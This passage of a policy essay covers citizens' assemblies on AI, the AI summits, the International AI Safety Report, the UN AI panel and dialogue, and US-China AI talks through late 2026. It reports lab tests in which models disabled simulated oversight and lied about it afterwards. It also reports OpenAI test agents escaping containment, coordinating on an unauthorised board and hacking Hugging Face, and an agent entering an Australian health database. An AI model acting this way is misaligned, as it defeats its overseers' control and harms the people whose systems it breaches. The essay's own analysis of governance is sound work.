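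Much of this gap comes from partly adopted proposals, which a minister can count as adopted and a critic can count as broken promises. For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. Parliament's 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours, and the ban eventually applied to three routes. When the citizens met again to grade the government's response, they gave it 3.3 out of 10.

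Figures across many cases look encouraging, but follow-up data is missing for most of them. OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 lottery-based processes in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *OECD Deliberative Democracy Database (2023)*, a process qualifies only if it lasted at least a full day and a public authority sponsored it. The second condition excludes the 2021 Global Assembly. In 2020 the OECD had follow-up data for only 55 of nearly 300 cases. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of those 55 cases, and none of them in six cases. Authorities that ignored the recommendations have less reason to publish what happened next, so the true rate is probably lower. Most of the cases were also local or regional, where a council could act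 on the advice without anyone else's permission.

| | World Wide Views, 2009 and 2015 | Global Assembly, 2021 | Irish assembly on abortion | French climate convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor with power to act? | No, though UN and host officials gave support | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreed finding? | No, only votes by participants | No, only a declaration by its members | Yes, parliament used the recommendations as a basis for its own | Partly, the government accepted most proposals in principle |
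| Change of position? | None traced | None traced | Yes, among some party leaders | Some, on particular measures |
| Rule? | None traced | None traced | Yes, by referendum and a later law | Yes, but weaker than the citizens asked for |
| Kept? | No rule to keep | No rule to keep | Yes | In part |

### What people outside the room think

A government needs to know whether people outside an assembly will accept its result, even if its members are satisfied. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested this in an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium (*Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, 2023). Some read about a decision that elected politicians had made in the usual way, and others read about a decision made after a group of citizens had given advice. Compared with those who read about the usual process, people were more supportive of the political system if the government adopted the advice in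 full and less supportive if it ignored the advice.

These were immediate reactions to a made-up story in one country, so the size of the effect in real politics is unclear. But the direction makes sense and fits the French case, and it raises a problem for plans to hold a global assembly first and look for someone to act on it afterwards.

Advice can also change minds if it reaches people. In 2010 a panel of 24 Oregon voters studied a ballot measure that would lengthen some prison sentences, and opposed it by 21 to 3. The state printed a statement of the panel's reasons in the pamphlet it sent to every voter. John Gastil and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which people who read the statement were considerably less likely to support the measure. The measure still passed with about 57 per cent of the vote, but most voters probably hadn't read the statement.

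### What AI companies asked, and what they changed

AI companies have run the largest public consultations on AI so far. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who once advised OpenAI on public input, describes several of them in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She thinks they prove that large-scale consultation is possible and that the companies have done far too little with it.

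| Company | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries, in small online groups | Harassment in virtual reality |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 each time, in several countries | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and keeping of data |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways of collecting public input |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot |
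| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | How they use AI and what they hope for |

Only the Meta forums asked people in different countries to deliberate in groups. In the 2023 forum, which covered Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, majorities accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or behave like humans, as long as users know. Meta said the results would inform its work, but it's hard to connect them to a particular product change. Two years later, after press reports about Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, Siu (2025) complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group still often decides such rules behind closed doors. Siu helps run the Stanford laboratory that worked with Meta on the 2022 forum, and so has seen the process up close but also works in a field that would benefit from more forums.

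Anthropic's 2023 exercise has the clearest link to a product. The company trained an experimental model on principles the public had supplied, and in some areas that model gave less biased answers than the standard one. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the written rules for its Claude models. But in January 2026, it published a much longer set of rules that a small internal team had written with advice from a few outside experts. The 81,000 people interviewed in 2025 were all Claude users, and each spoke individually to an AI without discussing anything with the others.

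In all these exercises the sponsor chose the questions. Most were about how a product should behave, and none were about how fast the company should develop the next one.

### Should an assembly set the pace of frontier AI?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, should slow down, and promised to let outside evaluators into their companies. Eleven days after the first statement, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a global citizens' assembly could make such a slowdown hold. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

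The argument starts from a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will. Landemore and Tang think the races between companies and between Washington and Beijing work like this. If so, nobody has to force the players to slow down. They need assurance that the others are slowing down too, which takes verification and a witness they all believe. The evaluators could provide some of the verification. But the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The assembly is meant to help provide the missing credibility.

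Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on what the players believe about the danger. The simple game described earlier was a stag hunt only when both states thought the danger was high. When both thought it was low, each did better by racing, and no witness could have changed that. The first official responses in September were not promising, because a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated won't see the race as a stag hunt. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition".

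It is also unclear how much a lay assembly could add to verification. Its members can't tell whether a company is secretly training a model, so they would have to rely on inspectors, and a government that distrusts the inspectors has little reason to trust people who rely on them. The assembly is better suited to judging how much risk companies should be allowed to impose on everyone else, because that is a value judgement and its members are as entitled to an opinion on it as anyone.

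But then the assembly's answer can't be decided in advance. In one poll that Austin cites, 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. People elsewhere may disagree. In an August essay, Landemore expects more emphasis on development in Africa and India, and a fair assembly might decide that poorer countries have the most to lose from waiting. Anyone who supports the assembly as a way to slow AI down would have to accept that result too.

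Most critics will point out that an assembly has no authority over states. Landemore accepts this, and compares the statement of principles proposed in the August essay with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but has gained influence over decades. Governments that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because only governments and companies could impose those penalties, so some of them would have to commit before the assembly met.

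*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a more direct route within one country. A hundred Americans chosen by lottery would serve for two years and select three sets of rules for AI models from those submitted. The federal government would then buy only models that follow one of the three sets. No company would have to comply, but few would want to lose federal contracts. The scheme would give citizens real power without a new treaty, but only over the behaviour of models the American government buys, so it would put little pressure on Chinese companies.

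Control by sponsors is a harder problem for Landemore's August plan, because its first stage would use the AI companies' own models to question hundreds of millions of people and summarise their answers. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average person and flattened moral differences. As safeguards, Landemore proposes having several companies' models produce competing drafts, publishing regional differences, and letting human deliberation correct the result. National assemblies and referendums would follow, and then a final global assembly, preferably under the UN. These later stages would involve far more people, which answers the objection that a hundred are too few, but they would take years, and the companies would already have shaped the first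 draft.

Some current efforts aim to make citizen deliberation permanent. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a standing global assembly that was to begin with climate and might later take up AI. A separate campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, aims to make citizen deliberation a regular part of international AI governance.

Assemblies could also do smaller jobs that need less authority. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency, when there would be little time to consult anyone. Another could judge afterwards whether the officials had acted legitimately. These are questions about values, and the people who would use the answers are known from the start.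 A national government could commission either assembly now and say beforehand how it would respond. The Irish experience suggests that citizens' advice has the best chance of being used under these conditions.

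## What have the AI summits, scientific reports and UN dialogue produced?

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Governments have since held three more summits, supported a series of scientific reports, set up a scientific panel at the United Nations and met for a UN dialogue in Geneva. None of this has produced a binding rule. In autumn 2026 a group of governments began to ask for rules, but by then AI agents had broken into real computer systems, so it is not obvious whether the governments were responding to the reports or to the break-ins.

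### Four summits

In the Bletchley declaration, the signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and that they should identify which risks they shared and establish the scientific evidence on them. They committed to little beyond supporting that research and meeting again. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an essay by the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds two aims, giving companies a place to present their safety plans and building towards cooperation across geopolitical divides.

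Six months later, in Seoul, ministers asked a more precise question: at what point would the risk from a frontier model become severe? If the experiments with hidden danger points apply here, this was the most useful question raised at any of the summits. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a statement saying they would develop proposals for such thresholds before the next summit. China took part in the session but did not sign. Separately, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would treat as intolerable.

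The proposals were due at the Paris summit in February 2025, but its final statement did not mention thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover innovation and investment. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new scientific report was given a back room. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

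About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, which Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won't Join International Treaty* summarises as a call for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. The statement was not a treaty, despite that headline. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to the wording on diversity and inclusion. The Straits Times blamed American pressure for most of the retreat from safety, but that can't be the whole explanation, because France had chosen the summit's new name by May 2024, before Donald Trump won his second term.

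India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and moved the agenda towards access. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote beforehand that AI safety was closely tied to inclusion for India and other developing countries, and asked for fair access to computing power and data. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives.

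| Summit | Main question | What participants took on | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Which frontier risks do countries share? | Support for a scientific report, and further meetings | No major AI power |
| Seoul, 2024 | When does a model's risk become severe? | Proposals for thresholds by the next summit, and safety frameworks from 16 companies | China, from the ministers' statement |
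| Paris, 2025 | How can AI be open, inclusive and sustainable? | General principles | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | How can more countries benefit from AI? | Voluntary initiatives | No major AI power |

The Seoul question had a deadline, which the ozone case suggested was valuable, but nobody was responsible for enforcing it. On ozone, UNEP ran both the workshops and the negotiations that followed. The AI summits had no permanent secretariat, so each host could change the topic, as France did. The companies did rather better than the ministers, with 12 of them publishing or updating safety frameworks in 2025, although these differ in the risks they cover.

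### How experts wrote the International AI Safety Report

The scientific work that began at Bletchley continued after interest in it faded at the summits. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full edition, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The British government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, ran the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, was the chair.

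According to the abstract of the report by Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser. The advisers commented on drafts, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the text and used the comments "where appropriate". No government could block a sentence, as it can in the IPCC's summary, but as a result no government has accepted the findings either. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual writer or the governments that supported it.

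China nominated an adviser, but the United States did not. The US government had supported the first edition, in January 2025. According to Bengio, US officials commented on drafts of the second edition, but the government then declined to back the final version. It never explained whether it objected to the content or was withdrawing from another international project. The second edition therefore lacks the endorsement of the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies.

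On disputed points, the report describes the rival views and tries to explain why they differ. Its chapter on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy them. The evidence they review includes laboratory tests in which models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it afterwards. But agents at the time of writing lost track of long tasks, so they could not have carried out the long plans that these scenarios require.

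This helps negotiators because it breaks one large argument into smaller ones that researchers can study. But the report gives no probability for loss of control, so a government that wants to race to develop AI can cite the sceptics in it.

People can agree on a list of dangers and still disagree about which to tackle first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the years to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8 per cent of them. Random picks would have given each risk about 12.5 per cent, so the experts agreed more than chance would predict, but no risk came close to a majority.

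There is some evidence that governments have used the report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) links it to SB 53, a Californian law that requires developers of frontier AI to report serious incidents. The paper also summarises a private meeting of policy experts in July 2026, where participants said that the report's three categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. If so, American and Chinese lawmakers have drawn on the same source. This evidence is thin, because the speakers were anonymous and only the report's first edition could have influenced SB 53, which California passed in September 2025. Neither country adopted these laws as part of an agreement with the other.

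### The Singapore list of research questions

In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, more than 100 researchers met in Singapore to agree on what safety research the world needed. They came from 11 countries and included people from leading American companies and from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of the meeting, sorts the questions into three groups: how to assess the risk from a system, how to build systems that behave as intended, and how to monitor and control them after release. It also identifies work that rivals could share without giving up an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

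This is about as close as AI coordination has come to a pure list of shared questions. American and Chinese researchers could agree on it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or who should lead, as Sunstein would expect. But the participants spoke for themselves, and the list did not oblige any government or company to fund the work. Some of the same people later helped with the 2026 safety report. There is no well-documented case of anyone starting or redirecting a research programme because of the list. Most of its topics were already active fields in 2025, so later work on them is weak evidence that the list changed research.

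### The UN panel

Britain set up and runs the process that produces the safety report. To give every country a part, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 and created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews existing evidence every year, and governments and others discuss it in the dialogue. Neither has a mandate to negotiate rules.

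The Secretary-General recommended 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. The other 72 member states did not vote.

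Even the supporters wanted different things. China asked the panel to make capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) a core issue. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements, and to publish them.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with a full one due in 2027. According to the summary by United Nations (2026), its central finding is that governments need scientific evidence to manage AI, but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The panel also estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The length of software task that AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lagged behind.

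The panel's two chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, refused to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence, a long-standing problem for scientific assessments. But *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio called for frontier AI licensing when he addressed the Council in September. A government that dislikes licensing now has an easy reason to distrust the panel. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues had already argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

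Participants in the July meeting saw growing agreement on AI risks, partly because the safety report and the UN report cover many of the same issues. But Bengio has a leading role in both reports, so they are weaker evidence of a scientific consensus than two reports produced separately would be.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. The delegations, which included more than 60 ministers, came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

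More than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the meeting, and they were split over its purpose. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups, such as companies and civil society organisations, ranked safety first. The chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, therefore had to find common ground between these positions.

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the chairs saw "emerging convergence":

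- AI holds promise for development, if people weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and help.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

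It is hard to imagine a government disagreeing with these, so we can learn only a limited amount from the agreement. None of the four mentions loss of control, thresholds or incident reporting. The text is also only a chair's summary. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions had asked for much more, wanting the summary to call for prohibitions or moratoriums on uses such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction.

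Tanner and colleagues heard divided views of the meeting from experts. Some called it a glass half full, because the scientific panel had widened the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to include safety, and developing countries had their first real chance to influence the global discussion. Others found it abstract and saw no clear next steps. They pointed out that the panel has three years to work, while the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

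In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) praised the chairs for asking participants what the dialogue should add to the many existing forums. Their main criticism is that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, so another place to discuss them does not help much. They want the dialogue to separate issues that still need deliberation from those that are ready for obligations. This is a sensible rule for any question-led process, though governments will disagree about which issues belong in each group. Before the meeting, in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, Knight proposed judging the dialogue by whether it left behind lasting ways to learn and coordinate, and by that standard its only result so far is a second meeting.

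### The autumn of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel described the episode in a short brief, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). When the General Assembly opened in September, AI came up in 128 of the 194 opening speeches, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

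On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which began as a Finnish and Norwegian initiative. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

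The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or India. The first demand starts from an answer, since it names a rule. The third is weaker than it seems, because exploring an institution doesn't commit anyone to building one. Still, the thresholds returned after disappearing between the Seoul and Paris summits.

Two days later France convened the Security Council for its first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. The same day, Australia's prime minister, who had signed the Nordic call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with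 narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

In an IPS Journal essay, a former OECD official complained that nobody from civil society and no women had briefed the Council. The official also recommended that governments decide what a new AI body has to do before creating it, which is how they set up the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

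The Council did not agree on an approach. China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported.

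Kratsios also told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Taken alone, this is a good argument for starting with questions, but the United States had voted seven months earlier against the UN panel whose job is to improve that understanding. Kratsios wanted each government to build its own expertise and share good practice. That position is coherent, but it leaves no shared findings to base rules on. The European Community had likewise asked for more study when it did not want trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

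At the General Assembly, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that his model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied.

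On 30 November Burnham gave the plan more detail. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

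None of these principles yet sets a limit on acceptable risk. The AI Security Institute is supposed to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Politico, as relayed by the Greek site Enikos, reported that few people knew what form the compact would take and that it would need approval from Washington and Beijing. It expected private talks at first and a deal, if there is one, at the Manchester summit in November 2027. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act.

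### Did the reports or the incidents bring this about?

| Process | Agreed finding? | Change of position? | Rule? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Only that frontier AI carries particular risks | Yes, but away from safety after Seoul | None binding, only company promises | In part, by the companies |
| International AI Safety Report | A range of expert views, without American backing | Some signs in domestic law | None between countries | No rule to keep |
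| Singapore Consensus | No, an agreed list of questions | None traced | None | No rule to keep |
| UN panel and dialogue | A preliminary report, and a chairs' summary of broad themes | None clearly traced | None | No rule to keep |
| Proposals of autumn 2026 | None needed for the call | Yes, by France and others, but not by the United States | None yet | No rule to keep |

France's position changed most visibly. At the Paris summit in 2025, the organisers allowed delegates to be told that existential risk was science fiction. Nineteen months later, a French minister chaired a Security Council meeting whose topics included the loss of human control over AI.

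The timing of that change does not show what caused it. The UN panel reported on 1 July, the OpenAI agents broke out the same month, and in September the heads of two leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Any of these could have influenced a government. The wording of the Nordic call is better evidence. It opens with AI systems that evade safeguards and gain access to real systems, then mentions warnings from scientists and executives, but does not cite the safety report or the UN panel. Burnham, too, announced the guardrails just after a cyberattack, apparently with help from AI, had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline.

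Earlier proposals had also got little response. Mohan (2025) reported in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 in November 2025 for a global AI compact with human oversight and a ban on certain uses. The United States was boycotting that summit, and the proposal made no progress. Security Council members had also disagreed about central governance when they debated AI in September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected this pattern, writing after the Paris summit that a major incident might make governments take AI risks more seriously.

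The earlier work did give governments ideas and an institution they could use. Independent evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds all appear in the safety report, and governments had discussed thresholds in Seoul. Companies used the same terms in their own frameworks, so the report doesn't deserve all the credit. Britain's AI Security Institute is a clearer example. Britain founded the institute's forerunner around the time of the Bletchley summit, and three years later Burnham based the November speech on a letter from the institute warning that AI might outpace human control. The institute still depends on companies' goodwill. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cites reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

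Incidents probably prompted governments to act in September, and the earlier work helped shape what they asked for. The nuclear accident convention came about in a similar way, but its negotiators were better prepared because they already had an agreed definition of a reportable event. Governments had no common definition of an AI incident when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Bengio was still asking the Security Council for one in September. But New York and California have begun to coordinate their definitions.

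## What have American and Chinese talks on AI produced?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not published a shared definition of an AI incident. They have to negotiate one, whereas New York and California can each set a definition in their own laws. American and Chinese experts have discussed AI unofficially since 2019. The two governments held one official meeting on AI in May 2024 and did not resume talks until September 2026.

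### A glossary with two definitions for each term

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's CISS had held 14 rounds of dialogue by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The teams met in neutral countries and avoided publicity. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the official 2024 meeting, explains that they did so partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly.

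At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams worked on the first six terms of a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". For each term they compared the definitions that American and Chinese government agencies had published. They did not try to write shared definitions, which Brookings thought would mean settling for the lowest common denominator.

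This made sense because China had defined autonomous weapons narrowly in 2018, so an American official and a Chinese one could both promise human control over such weapons and mean different weapons. Paired definitions would reveal the difference before they signed anything, while a compromise might hide it, since each government could still read the words its own way.

An incident channel, however, needs a common threshold, which the teams' paired definitions of AI risk terms from 2025 do not supply.

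### Did the experts' view on nuclear weapons reach the presidents?

By early 2024, according to Brookings, the two teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed almost the same principle. Of the dialogue's results, this agreement seems the most likely to have influenced the governments, and it came before the presidents' statement.

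However, the American government did not need persuading. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. If the experts changed a government's position, it was probably China's, but Beijing has not published the records that would show whether they did.

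Official talks may also explain the nuclear agreement. The newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official meeting of May 2024. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, mentions a narrower official working group on nuclear command and control that year. Historians can trace the Pugwash scientists' black boxes from a meeting in London to a Soviet negotiating position, but nobody has published comparable evidence linking the experts' talks on AI to the nuclear agreement. The experts may well have made the wording familiar to Chinese officials, which would be useful but a much smaller achievement than persuading them.

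The principle was also fairly easy to accept, because neither government had shown any wish to let a machine decide on nuclear war. It left open how far AI may help with earlier steps, such as detecting an attack or recommending a response. Sun Chenghao of CISS, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun wants the two countries to divide those systems into steps, assess the risk at each one and look for limits that both can accept.

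### Red lines from scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists partly inspired by Pugwash, began in England in October 2023. The participants have asked governments for rules from the start. Their first statement called for governments to register the most capable models and for leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to:

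- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

Later meetings, in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, turned to how to enforce such limits. The scientists asked for emergency plans, for developers to show that their models are safe, and for research into verification.

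Scientists from rival countries agreed on answers as well as questions within a few days, but they were not giving anything up on behalf of a government. Washington and Beijing have not adopted the five lines in any agreement. Two months after the scientists agreed, ministers in Seoul discussed severe risks, some of which overlap with the scientists' list. This is weak evidence that the scientists influenced Seoul, because some companies had started writing thresholds for such risks in 2023.

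The lines would also need more precise definitions before anyone could apply them. For example, to apply the fourth line when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a regulator would have had to decide which losses count as serious and whether agents that escape from a test are acting by themselves.

### One meeting in Geneva, then two years of silence

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI and how to govern it. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had complained about American restrictions on Chinese AI. Sun says the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. That seems overstated, since they didn't formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

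Neither government seems to have explained publicly why there was no second round. The American election and the trade war of 2025 are obvious possible reasons, but the Biden administration had eight months left in office after Geneva and didn't hold another round. Kimmel writes that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes. The first description matches the public accounts of Geneva, though these are two statements too short to show how the officials spent the day.

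In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, and he expected talks within four to eight weeks. The first session took place about four months later, during a round of trade talks in September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to Chinese state television.

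Holding the session within the trade talks gave AI a place in meetings that both governments were already attending. It also tied AI to a relationship that could easily break down again. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### The channel and the word for what it covers

A few days later, at their summit in Washington, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because to him it means fake.

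The disagreement is small, and each government could use its own word without losing anything. But researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, so the American text, taken literally, could exclude every ordinary model that might cause an incident. The officials presumably know what they mean, but the glossary was supposed to prevent this kind of confusion.

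Before the May summit, China's ambassador to Washington said the countries should "check brakes before setting off". After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He thought America was at least a year ahead and did not want to open up its AI to China. The channel was therefore limited to warning the other side when something had gone wrong.

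The two governments left the details to a further dialogue in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that there had been too little time in September to discuss specifics. According to the commentary, the officials first needed to settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a government that failed to report. Liu Chong of CICIR proposed a similar order. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would take the talks from a shared question to something like a rule.

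The commentary also suggests that a state could work with China before the federal government does. It reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said federal cooperation might be slow but California could try out arrangements with China first. A state can't speak for the American government in a crisis, but it could test whether a common reporting form works.

### What happened in November?

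The American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. News reports sometimes confused this meeting with the dialogue between their officials. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that the governments expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

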